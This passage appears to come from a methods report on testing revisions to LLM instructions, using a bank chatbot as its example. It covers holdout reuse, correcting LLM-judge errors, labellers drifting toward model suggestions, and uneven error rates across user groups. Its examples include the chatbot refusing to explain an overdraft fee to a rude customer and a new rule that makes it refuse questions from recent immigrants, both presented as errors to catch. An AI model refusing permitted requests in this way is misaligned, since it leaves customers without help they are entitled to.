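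A small set of cases can fail to show a real difference between two versions, or show one that doesn't exist. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions each got 16 of 24 development cases right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out cases.

The largest failure is in *MAGE* (2026), where prompts optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for the unoptimised prompt. Lucky selection can't explain the drop, since choosing among equally good prompts inflates a score without making the prompt worse. *MAGE* attributes it to overfitting on the 30 examples. A formatting problem, like the cut-off responses that Han and Kim found, could also produce a drop this large.

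Small samples can give reliable results. In *MODP* (2025), the differences between prompts on about 20 per cent of the data persisted on the other 80 per cent, and the researchers credit this to the sample being representative.

The team should still try several versions of the instructions, choose between them on one set of cases and score the best one on another. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports that choosing among five new prompts by their validation scores significantly improved results (p = 0.0014), while using the score only to accept or reject a single new prompt did not (p = 0.44). Most of the benefit apparently came from having more chances to find a good prompt.

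### Reusing a held-out set

The second set is a fair test only while nobody uses it to make decisions. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, an optimiser that received the test cases as feedback reached 95.3 per cent on them, compared with 73.4 per cent when it never saw them. Using the score alone has a similar but weaker effect. If the team revises the instruction after each disappointing score, the instruction gradually comes to fit those 50 questions.

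Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate the danger of reusing held-out data. They gave 20,000 records random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They split the records into a training set and a held-out set, and kept 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the labels in both. A classifier built from these attributes appeared to be over 63 per cent accurate on the held-out records.

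Their remedy is a *reusable holdout*, an algorithm that controls what an analyst learns from the held-out set. The version called Thresholdout compares a classifier's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set. If the difference is below a threshold (for example, four points plus a little random noise), the analyst receives only the training accuracy. If the difference is larger, the analyst receives the held-out accuracy with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns no more results. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

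The protection reduces accuracy, because the answers contain noise and can be off by as much as the threshold. The method also needs many held-out cases and is no use with a bank of only 50. Under the settings in the proof, keeping ten scores within ten points of the truth with 95 per cent probability would require about a million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those settings for direct use and chose looser ones for their experiment, which still used 10,000 held-out records.

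A small team can still use the idea of revealing less. Dwork and colleagues describe a second algorithm, SparseValidate, that gives only yes-or-no answers, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes another such method. The bank could ask a colleague to keep the held-out questions and report only whether a version passes a threshold set in advance. If a version no better than the old one has a one in 200 chance of passing by luck, and the team stops at the first pass, the risk of accepting such a version within ten attempts is at most one in 20. If the colleague describes the failures, those questions will no longer be held out.

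### When a model grades the replies

Free-text replies must be judged again after every revision, so many teams use an LLM judge. To measure the judge's errors, a person should label a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's ratings. If the judge's prompt includes the user's own labels as examples, as Lee and Kahng's does, the sample must exclude those examples because the prompt already contains the right answers. The sample should also include replies the judge passed, since checking only the failures would miss any bad replies it passed.

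Suppose the bank's labeller does this for 100 replies.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Incorrect reply | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of correct replies it passes, 72/80 or 0.90. Its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect replies it fails, 14/20 or 0.70. Its overall score of 78 per cent is close to the true 80, but only because its 14 mistakes nearly cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the mistakes enter the score. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average pass a share

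$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

If a revision raises the true accuracy to 0.90, the judge's score will be 0.81 + 0.03, or 0.84. A ten-point improvement appears as six points, because the judge shrinks every difference by a factor of $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, here 0.6. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.84 + 0.70 - 1}{0.60} = 0.90$$

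The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the team has only estimated $q_1$ and $q_0$. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected score a standard error of about 5.3 points, even if the judge rates an unlimited number of replies. If a person labelled 100 of the new version's replies and the team ignored the judge, the standard error would be 3.0 points.

A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same labels by adjusting the human score according to how the judge's ratings of the labelled replies differ from its ratings of the rest. Suppose a person marks 88 of 100 replies as correct, and the judge passes 83 of those 100 but 85 per cent of several thousand others. The labelled replies were evidently slightly harder than average, so PPI++ raises the human score. For a judge this accurate, it adds about 40 per cent of the two-point difference, giving 88.8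 per cent. Even unlimited ratings from this judge would improve the estimate only about as much as 32 more human labels. The judge is still useful for flagging possible regressions for a person to check.

Comparing two versions is riskier because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Suppose a revision makes the chatbot's replies longer and more confident, but their true accuracy stays at 0.80. If the change in style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.70 to 0.60, the chatbot's measured score rises by two percentage points.

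*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger distortion in a comparison of two models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the apparent deficit to 33 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put the first model ahead, but by about 15 points. Two versions of one instruction will usually produce more similar replies than two different models do, so the distortion should be smaller. A team should still measure the judge's errors on both versions before it trusts a small difference. It should also replace any examples in the judge's prompt that predate a new rule, because they may lead the judge to mark replies wrong for following that rule.

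### Conclusions that change with the prompt

When a research team uses a codebook to label documents, revising the codebook can change the study's conclusion as well as the score. *Large Language Model Hacking* measures how often this happens. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

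The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, and the smallest about half the time. The most common mistake was missing a real difference. Newer models may do better than those in the study, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3. But error rates approached 70 per cent for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where even a few wrong labels can change the outcome.

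By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could nearly always get the result they wanted. Where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses. This is the best-of-ten problem on a larger scale, and a high figure is unsurprising with 90 or more combinations. If each independently gave a false positive 5 per cent of the time, at least one would do so for 99 per cent of hypotheses. For 68.3 per cent of the real differences, some combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

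Better prompt writing offers little protection, because prompt choice explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in risk, while the task explained 21 per cent. Using 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers pooled human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

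A team should therefore finish revising its codebook and choose its model before it looks at the result it wants to report. If it revises the codebook afterwards, it should report the result under both versions. The study also recommends registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried.

### When the underlying model changes

A chatbot can get worse even when nobody edits its instructions. This may have happened to chatbots built on Gemini 2.5 Flash when requests began going to a newer model. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, which found that updates to hosted models used to detect toxic text turned 10.9 per cent of individual predictions from right to wrong. In 87.9 per cent of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

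Rules written for one model sometimes work for another. Tai and Li based their two edits to the political violence codebook on Llama's errors, but the edits also raised Gemma's held-out F1 for the Other category by 0.052. Their joint-credit rule improved Gemma's results and worsened Llama's. Nobody can tell from the wording which rules will transfer, so switching models requires the same tests as adding an instruction.

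If the team wants to change both the instruction and the model, it should test the old instruction on the new model first. Otherwise it won't know which change caused a regression. It may also find that the new model doesn't need some of the old rules.

Replacing the judge's model also changes the scores, even if the chatbot stays the same. Dealing with this takes less work, because the team can run the new judge on replies people have already labelled and recalculate its sensitivity and specificity.

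### A release checklist

1. Write down the exact version of the instruction, the chatbot's model and the judge's model, and the result that would justify a release.
2. Check that the labels follow the current policy, and replace any that a new rule has made obsolete.
3. Run the old instruction twice to see how many cases change by chance.
4. Run the old and new versions on the whole growing test set. Have a person read every regression and decide whether to fix it or accept it.
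5. Run both versions on a large random sample of recent questions, several thousand if possible. Label the questions on which their decisions differ, and count how many the revision fixed and broke, both overall and for each user group.
6. If an LLM judge grades the replies, measure its errors on a random sample from each version, with labels from someone who hasn't seen its ratings.
7. If the team chose between several versions, score only the winner on held-out cases that played no part in the choice. Report the number of cases, the standard error and the number of versions tried.
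8. Release the revision to a small share of customers first, and keep the old version ready to restore.
9. Add the new failures to the growing test set, replace any held-out questions the team has read, and repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model.

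## How the model's output influences the people who correct it

All the bank's scores depend on labels that should record what people want from the chatbot. But the people who supply those labels read the chatbot's replies, along with reasons, test questions and ratings that other models have written. If this material makes their judgements more like the model's, agreement will rise even though the chatbot is no better.

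### Where the influence enters

The model influences people most directly when they see its label beside a case, because accepting the label is easier than working out an answer. Rejecting it may also create work. In Lee and Kahng's system, a rejection leads to a request for a rationale and perhaps three more cases to label.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how requiring people to supply corrections affects their checking. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports, which the researchers had prepared by hand but presented as an AI's answers. Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they made significantly fewer corrections than the rest. They were no less accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. When people's corrections are used to revise a model's instructions,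 though, a missed error can leave the instructions without a rule they need. Workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to apply the task's rules. The second kind of error matters more to someone revising the instructions.

Suggested rationales affect the rule, because the system bases its proposed revision on the rationale the labeller picks. Suppose the chatbot refuses to explain an overdraft fee to a customer who swore at it. The labeller rejects the refusal, and the system offers two plausible rationales, "answer every question about fees" and "ignore rude language", which lead to different rules. Without these suggestions, the labeller might have written that the chatbot should answer the financial part of an angry message and leave the rest unanswered.

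The current instruction affects which failures people see, because an LLM reads it before writing the test questions. If the instruction covers credit scores in detail but not managing a dead relative's account, the LLM may never write a question about bereaved customers. In Lee and Kahng's simulations, 92 per cent of the generated cases were failures for at least one of the four personas, compared with 68 per cent when an LLM simply tried to make the model fail. The generator is good at finding cases that people would dispute, but this measure doesn't show which subjects the generator misses.

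An LLM judge can spread one bad label to other cases. Suppose the labeller carelessly accepts a refusal to discuss inheritance tax. That case may become an example in the judge's prompt, and the judge may then pass similar refusals. The labeller sees them already rated as correct and is less likely to object. Lee and Kahng don't report how often this happens, although *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that LLM judges are easily swayed even by a label that only names a text's source.

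### An experiment with 410 annotators

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether having a person approve every label is enough to keep out the model's mistakes. The pre-registered experiment had 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The main dataset had 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people read each quote and chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". A label counted if at least three people chose it.

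One group worked without help. Three others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from an AI, and one as highlighted options on the form. A fifth group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B. Schroeder and colleagues also compared no help with GPT-4's plain list on 200 quotes from a second dataset of conversations in Boston. The table gives the New York results for GPT-4, with ranges across the three formats, except in the last row, which covers only the plain list.

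| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four people chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Seconds per quote | 54 | 66–79 |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

People who saw the suggestions took longer than people who didn't, but they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. They felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, yet they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as people without suggestions. In Boston, people with suggestions also reported understanding the community better, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they were more confident about the task.

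GPT-4's labels were identical in both columns, so the rise in F1 from 0.47 to 0.79 came entirely from differences in people's labels. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 for the same reason. For a label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The suggestions also changed how common some motives appeared to be in the vaccination data. Without suggestions, people applied "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's plain list, they applied it to 19.

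Some of the added labels may have been right. People choosing from 20 labels probably overlook a few that apply, and a list of suggestions would remind them. The experiment had only one unaided group for each dataset, so it can't show how well two such groups would have agreed. An F1 of 0.47 may therefore partly reflect inconsistent labelling by people. But GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better (0.62) than either model's matched the unaided group's, which suggests that the models also applied the categories similarly to each other but differently from people.

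The specialists in *The LLM Effect* (2024) did not resist an LLM's suggestions very well, although Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might resist them better than crowdworkers. The specialists' labels for transcripts matched the LLM's 43.9 per cent of the time on average when they worked on their own, and 71.5 per cent when they saw its suggestions.

### How agreement rises without a better model

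Let $a$ be the share of cases on which a person labelling without help would agree with the model, and $s$ the share of the remaining cases on which the person accepts the model's answer after seeing it. Measured agreement is then

$$A = a + (1 - a)s$$

If the bank's labeller would agree with the chatbot on 70 of 100 questions without seeing its answers, there are 30 disagreements for the team to learn from. If the labeller sees the answers first and accepts 40 per cent of those 30, measured agreement rises to 82 per cent (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40), although the chatbot has not improved. The team then sees only 18 disagreements and won't write rules for the other 12.

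An acceptance rate of 40 per cent is realistic. The difference between the two figures in *The LLM Effect* corresponds to a rate of about 49 per cent. In the New York experiment, the groups that saw suggestions chose the equivalent of 68 to 78 per cent of the GPT-4 labels that the unaided group had left out.

Suppose the labeller reviews the 100 questions again with the chatbot's answers on screen, and accepts its answer in 40 per cent of the 18 remaining disagreements. Measured agreement rises to 89.2 per cent. The team then writes a new instruction that makes the chatbot answer all 100 questions as the labeller would have without help. The table shows how the old and new instructions score against each set of labels.

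| Labels used for scoring | Old instruction | Perfect instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given without help | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Labels after one review with suggestions | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Labels after two reviews with suggestions | 89.2% | 80.8% |

After one review, a 30-point improvement looks like a 6-point one. After two, the perfect instruction appears worse than the old one, and the growing test set contains about 19 false regressions. A careful team following its release checklist would reject the revision. The perfect instruction appears worse whenever the labeller has accepted the model's answer on more than half of the original disagreements.

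The second acceptance rate would probably be lower than the first, since the labeller has already rejected the model's answers on those cases once. But even if it were only 20 per cent, the old instruction would score 85.6 per cent and the perfect one would score 84.4. If the second round used new questions, measured agreement would stay at 82 per cent, provided the labeller's own opinions had not changed.

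### What repeated exposure does to people's own answers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether those opinions do change. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces in each set were more sad or more happy on average. People answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, although this was right for exactly half the sets. An image classifier trained on their answers classified sets as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. It exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent that favouring the more common answer improved its predictions.

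Fifty new people then worked with this classifier for 300 trials. In each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. They switched in 33 per cent of disagreements. The share of "more sad" among their first answers also rose, from 50 per cent before they worked with the classifier to 51 per cent in the first block of trials with it and 61 per cent in the last.

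People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's switched in only 11 per cent of disagreements, and their first answers did not drift. The classifier's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI each explain part of the difference. The share of "more sad" answers reached only 55 per cent when the researchers described the classifier as a person, and it also reached 55 per cent when they described human answers as an AI's.

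These results transfer only partly to labelling. The bank's labeller can reread the question and consult the policy, whereas someone who sees faces for half a second has nothing to reread and no written rule. The labeller can also correct the chatbot, while the classifier stayed the same throughout. Drift is likely to be weakest on questions that the policy clearly settles and strongest on borderline ones, which active learning and disagreement between models tend to select.

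Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, taught students an explicit rule for classifying fictitious tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI then advised them on 60 samples and was always wrong about those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. Students who knew nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29 per cent of these samples. After the researchers announced that they had disconnected the AI, the students still misclassified 19 per cent, compared with 3 per cent of samples with the reverse proportions, on which its advice had been right. The AI's errors evidently still had some influence on the students, even though they knew the rule and could see the cells. The unaided test followed immediately, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

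In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) report four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, while recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. The second experiment reproduced the main effects with new participants. Once recommendations were introduced, people always saw them before choosing, so these experiments don't test whether their unaided judgement had changed.

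Neither team repeated Glickman and Sharot's design, so the drift in first answers needs an independent replication. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, complains that researchers in this field rarely register their plans or share their data. Schroeder and colleagues and Beck and colleagues pre-registered their experiments, and Vicente and Matute pre-registered their first, so these experiments are better evidence than much of the field's work.

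### When the suggestion is right

Accepting the model's answer is sometimes right. If the bank's labeller had initially been wrong on four of the 12 questions where they deferred to the model, the chatbot's true accuracy would be 74 per cent, and the measured 82 per cent would overstate it by eight points instead of 12.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 items of text in several languages for attributes of the speaker. An LLM later found labels they had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!". People tend to miss labels when they have many to consider, and a model can check every label for every item.

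Good advice can also improve people's unaided judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, always before seeing an algorithm's answer. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They thought this algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, but the two effects were about equally large.

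Suggested rationales have a similar benefit. One of Lee and Kahng's participants found it hard to explain why a reply was wrong and said that seeing the options helped. Twelve of the 16 participants rated the full system six or seven out of seven for clarifying their policy decisions, while six rated the baseline that high. Suggestions may help someone who can recognise a bad reply but not explain it to write a better rule.

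People do not always accept a model's suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelling tweets corrected many of a model's suggestions and seemed fairly resistant to its errors. That model made some conspicuous mistakes, but a current LLM's mistakes are usually more plausible and therefore harder to notice.

### Labelling before looking

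The safeguards differ in whether they prevent the influence or only measure it.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label first, then see the suggestion | Several experiments with wrong advice | Little or no extra time | People may ignore good advice, and first answers can drift |
| People always label one set blind | Direct comparison with other labels | Labels that the team can't use for revision | Leaves the other labels unprotected |
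| The system never shows its predictions | Follows from the experiments above | No help with slips | Impossible when people must judge the output itself |
| A warning about errors | Three experiments with simulated AI | One sentence | Removes only part of the effect |

Having people label before they see the model's output has the best experimental support. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took about as long as the others, rarely changed their minds, and found the AI less useful. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its findings first did slightly better. A team whose model is already more accurate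 than its labellers would likewise lose a little accuracy by having them label first.

The benefit of answering first is clearer when the advice is wrong. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers classroom scenarios with sound or misleading advice and asked them to choose a plan and a rationale. When the advice was misleading, those who answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of getting both right and 60 per cent lower odds of copying the whole recommendation. Both their plans and their rationales were better, which suggests that the bank's labellers should write a reason before they see the LLM's two suggestions.

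With sound advice, those who answered first did slightly worse. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.60 to 1.13, which doesn't rule out a real drop in performance. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found a similar pattern in simulated legal judgements. People were more accurate when they decided before seeing incorrect AI support, and in the larger of its two experiments, deciding first did not significantly reduce accuracy when the support was correct.

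For the chatbot, the labeller can read the customer's question and decide whether it deserves an answer before the reply appears. They can also note what a good reply should contain before they read the actual reply and judge its wording. The system should hide the judge's rating and any explanation until the labeller has finished, since explanations may pull people towards the model's standard, as they seemed to in the study by He and colleagues. It can then show the judge's rating where the labeller and the judge disagree, and prompt the labeller to look again. If the team keeps both the first and the final label, it can calculate its own acceptance rate.

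To measure how far the model's output shifts people's labels, a team can hide it for a random share of the cases it has to label anyway, called a blind set. The team then compares how often people agree with the model on those cases and on the rest. With 50 cases in each group, a 12-point gap between 70 and 82 per cent would have a standard error of 8.5 points, too large to be sure the gap is real. With 200 in each, the standard error would be 4.2 points. Smaller sets can still reveal large problems. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of LLM bias about political conflicts, two people scored 50 pairs of responses without seeing any model's assessment, and they agreed with each other clearly better than either LLM judge agreed with them.

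Warnings take little effort but are less effective. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the samples on which it gave bad advice, compared with 29 per cent for students who had read nothing. After the AI was removed, the figures were 7 and 19 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced the lasting bias. In the third, people who received a warning and AI advice still made more errors than people who received no advice. Labelling the suggestions as an AI's had little effect in the New York experiment, and a bonus for the most accurate workers did not help in the study by Beck and colleagues.

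Labelling an item before seeing the model's answer doesn't remove the influence of answers seen on earlier items. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before they saw the classifier's response, and their answers still drifted towards the classifier's over 300 trials. The bank's held-out questions should therefore go to a colleague who knows the policy but hasn't spent the past few months reviewing the chatbot's replies.

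## Whose judgements count and how errors fall across users

A colleague who labels the bank's held-out questions blind still applies one reading of the policy to customers who write in many different ways. How much this matters depends on who sets the rules and who is affected by them.

### Who sets the rules for whom

People who tune a tool for personal use only have to satisfy themselves. Wang and colleagues scored each comment filter against 100 labels from its creator, so two filters could treat the same comment differently and both be right. Consistency here means consistency over time, so a filter that removed a comment last week should remove a similar one this week unless its user has changed their mind. The growing test set can be used to check this.

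At the bank, one person sets rules for many customers, so consistency means treating similar customers alike. If two customers ask the same thing about an overdraft, both should get an answer, even if one writes textbook English and the other writes in dialect. Close agreement between the model and the labeller doesn't guarantee this, because the labeller may also misread the customer who writes in dialect.

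Sometimes a group sets the rules together, as the moderators of a large forum do. Members may draft competing versions or translate the rules for different parts of the forum. The versions should give compatible results, so that a post that breaks the English rules also breaks the Spanish ones. The group can have the model apply both versions to the same posts, then discuss each post where the results differ.

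People can start using a tool in a different situation without anyone noticing the change. Wang's participants built personal filters but imagined using them on the comments under their own videos, where each filter would have decided what other people could say. A preference that needs no justification in a private feed would then apply to everyone who comments.

### A rising average that hides a loss

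Suppose the bank's chatbot keeps answering off-topic questions, and the team adds a rule that it should help only if the customer names a financial product. For 90 per cent of customers, accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent. The other 10 per cent are new to the language and write "the money I send my mother" instead of "international transfer". The chatbot now refuses many of their questions, and their accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The average is

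$$0.9 \times 84 + 0.1 \times 60 = 81.6$$

so the revision appears to gain 1.6 points. Of every 1,000 questions, the larger group gets 36 more correct replies and the smaller group gets 20 fewer.

The team's random sample of 50 questions would contain about five from the smaller group. The chatbot would get about four of them right before the revision and three after it, and one extra mistake is too little to draw a conclusion from. To detect the loss, the team has to score the smaller group separately, using enough of its questions. The third column of the table applies Tai and Li's rule that a test should contain about eight affected cases, assuming that the team runs both versions on the same questions and that every change is for the worse.

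| Cases from the group | Margin around a score of 80% | Smallest loss the team would probably notice | Random questions needed to find these cases, if the group is 10% of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 32 points | 250 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 16 points | 500 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 8 points | 1,000 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 2 points | 4,000 |

Fifty cases are enough to find the loss in the bank's example, because about ten of them would change from right to wrong. Finding a loss of five points would take about 160 cases.

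Scoring many groups creates false alarms. If the team checks 20 groups and flags any drop in score that had a one in 20 chance of arising by luck, it should expect about one false alarm even if the revision harmed nobody. It should retest a flagged group on new cases before rewriting the rule.

We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the trade-off is acceptable. A person choosing a filter for their own feed can accept any trade-off they like, but a bank that refuses to answer two in five questions from recent immigrants may be breaking its own policy or the law. Whoever is responsible for the policy should decide how large a loss any group may suffer, preferably before anyone sees the results.

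### Measured differences between groups

Some of the clearest measurements of unequal error come from moderation. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the community. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs as harmful. Real moderators often don't know who wrote a post, so some of these errors may be unavoidable without more information.

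Differences like these depend partly on which test cases are included for each group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged as hateful 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, a kind of test item that exists for only some groups. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group they named, the gap in false alarms mostly disappeared, but a gap in missed hate speech remained.

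Both comparisons are useful. Swapping the group while keeping the sentence fixed tests whether the model treats similar cases the same way. It doesn't test how the model handles expressions that only one group uses, and people who use them still have their posts removed. The bank could do the same by asking recent immigrants to rephrase 50 questions, and it should also collect questions that these customers wrote themselves.

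Errors also vary by language. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in 2022. Automatic detection was particularly poor in non-European languages. The researchers then simulated moderators reviewing the tweets that a classifier ranked as most hateful and most widely seen. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, users would have seen substantially less hate speech in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have been effectively unmoderated. This gap came partly from the classifiers and partly from how Twitter had allocated its moderators, and changing a model's instructions would not fix that allocation.

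Giving a model a written policy doesn't make it equally accurate across languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety classifiers in African languages, every model family scored highest in English. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which takes its policy from the prompt, had an F1 of 97.26 out of 100 in English. The paper warns that such scores don't carry over to languages with little training data.

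Error rates also differ between dialects of one language. According to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in African American Vernacular English as in General American English, although it missed joy in only about 9 per cent of texts on average. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that an older toxicity classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English. This is one researcher's benchmark of one model, but it illustrates how a single cut-off for removing posts can affect speakers of different dialects unequally.

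A model's labels can also match some people's labels more closely than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) built profiles of models' labelling from several datasets. On three of them, the models' labelling was consistently furthest from that of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to that of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On another, the pattern varied from model to model, so a team can't assume that a gap measured on one dataset will appear in the team's own data.

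All of these studies tested models or instructions at one point in time, so none measured whether revisions in a co-evolution loop widened or narrowed the gaps. The loop experiments by Lee and Kahng, Shankar and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues compared results with the participants' own judgements, so they could not detect a revision that suited its author and harmed someone else. It is unknown how often real loops produce such revisions.

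### How the imbalance can grow

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, explain how a small gap could widen over many rounds. People whom a system serves badly are more likely to leave. The next version then learns from data that contain fewer of their cases, serves them worse still, and drives more of them away. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users in one round, the expected number in the next is

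$$\lambda_k' = \lambda_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of its users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The model assumes that users decide independently, that fewer stay as errors increase, and that each new version minimises the average error over whoever is left.

This example assumes that nobody changes the instruction again after the bank's revision and that, as in one of Hashimoto's examples, the share of users who stay each month equals the model's accuracy for their group. Each customer asks one question a month, and each month 180 new customers join the larger group and 20 join the smaller. These numbers would have kept the size of both groups stable at the old accuracy of 80 per cent.

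| Months after the revision | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 936 | 80 | 7.9% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 992 | 61 | 5.8% | 82.6% |
| Eventually | 1,125 | 50 | 4.3% | 83.0% |

Average accuracy rises by another 1.4 points because customers the chatbot fails have left, although it serves nobody better than before. Later revisions can then do more harm to the smaller group and still raise the average. When that group made up 10 per cent of customers, a rule that lowered its accuracy by 20 points had to raise the larger group's by more than 2.2 points to increase the average. Now that the group makes up 4.3 per cent, a gain of 0.9 points is enough.

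A classifier can come to favour one group even when the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size and a classifier that initially worked well for both. Chance differences in accuracy gave one group slightly more data, and the classifier began to favour it. In most runs, the other group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. This can happen when helping one group hurts the other and users are quick to leave. If one rule works well for everybody, small differences between the groups may not grow.

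The evidence from people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on different mixtures of tweets in African American and Standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten assigned tweets in one of the dialects and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers simulated the later rounds from these answers because live rounds would have cost too much. The study therefore measured what workers said after copying other people's tweets, and it is easier to say one would stop using a system than to stop using it.

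Nobody appears to have tested this mechanism on written instructions, where it would work somewhat differently. A rule stays in the instructions even if fewer people need it, unless the team deletes or overrides it. If the team keeps departed customers' cases in its growing test set, the tests will show the regression. The danger is greatest when the team chooses its cases from recent traffic and complaints. Bank customers can't easily leave, but they can give up on the chatbot and call instead. Users can also stay but stop reporting mistakes, so their cases disappear from the complaints even though the number of users hasn't changed. The bank should track how many questions and complaints come from each group, and treat a fall in complaints as good news only if the group is still asking questions.

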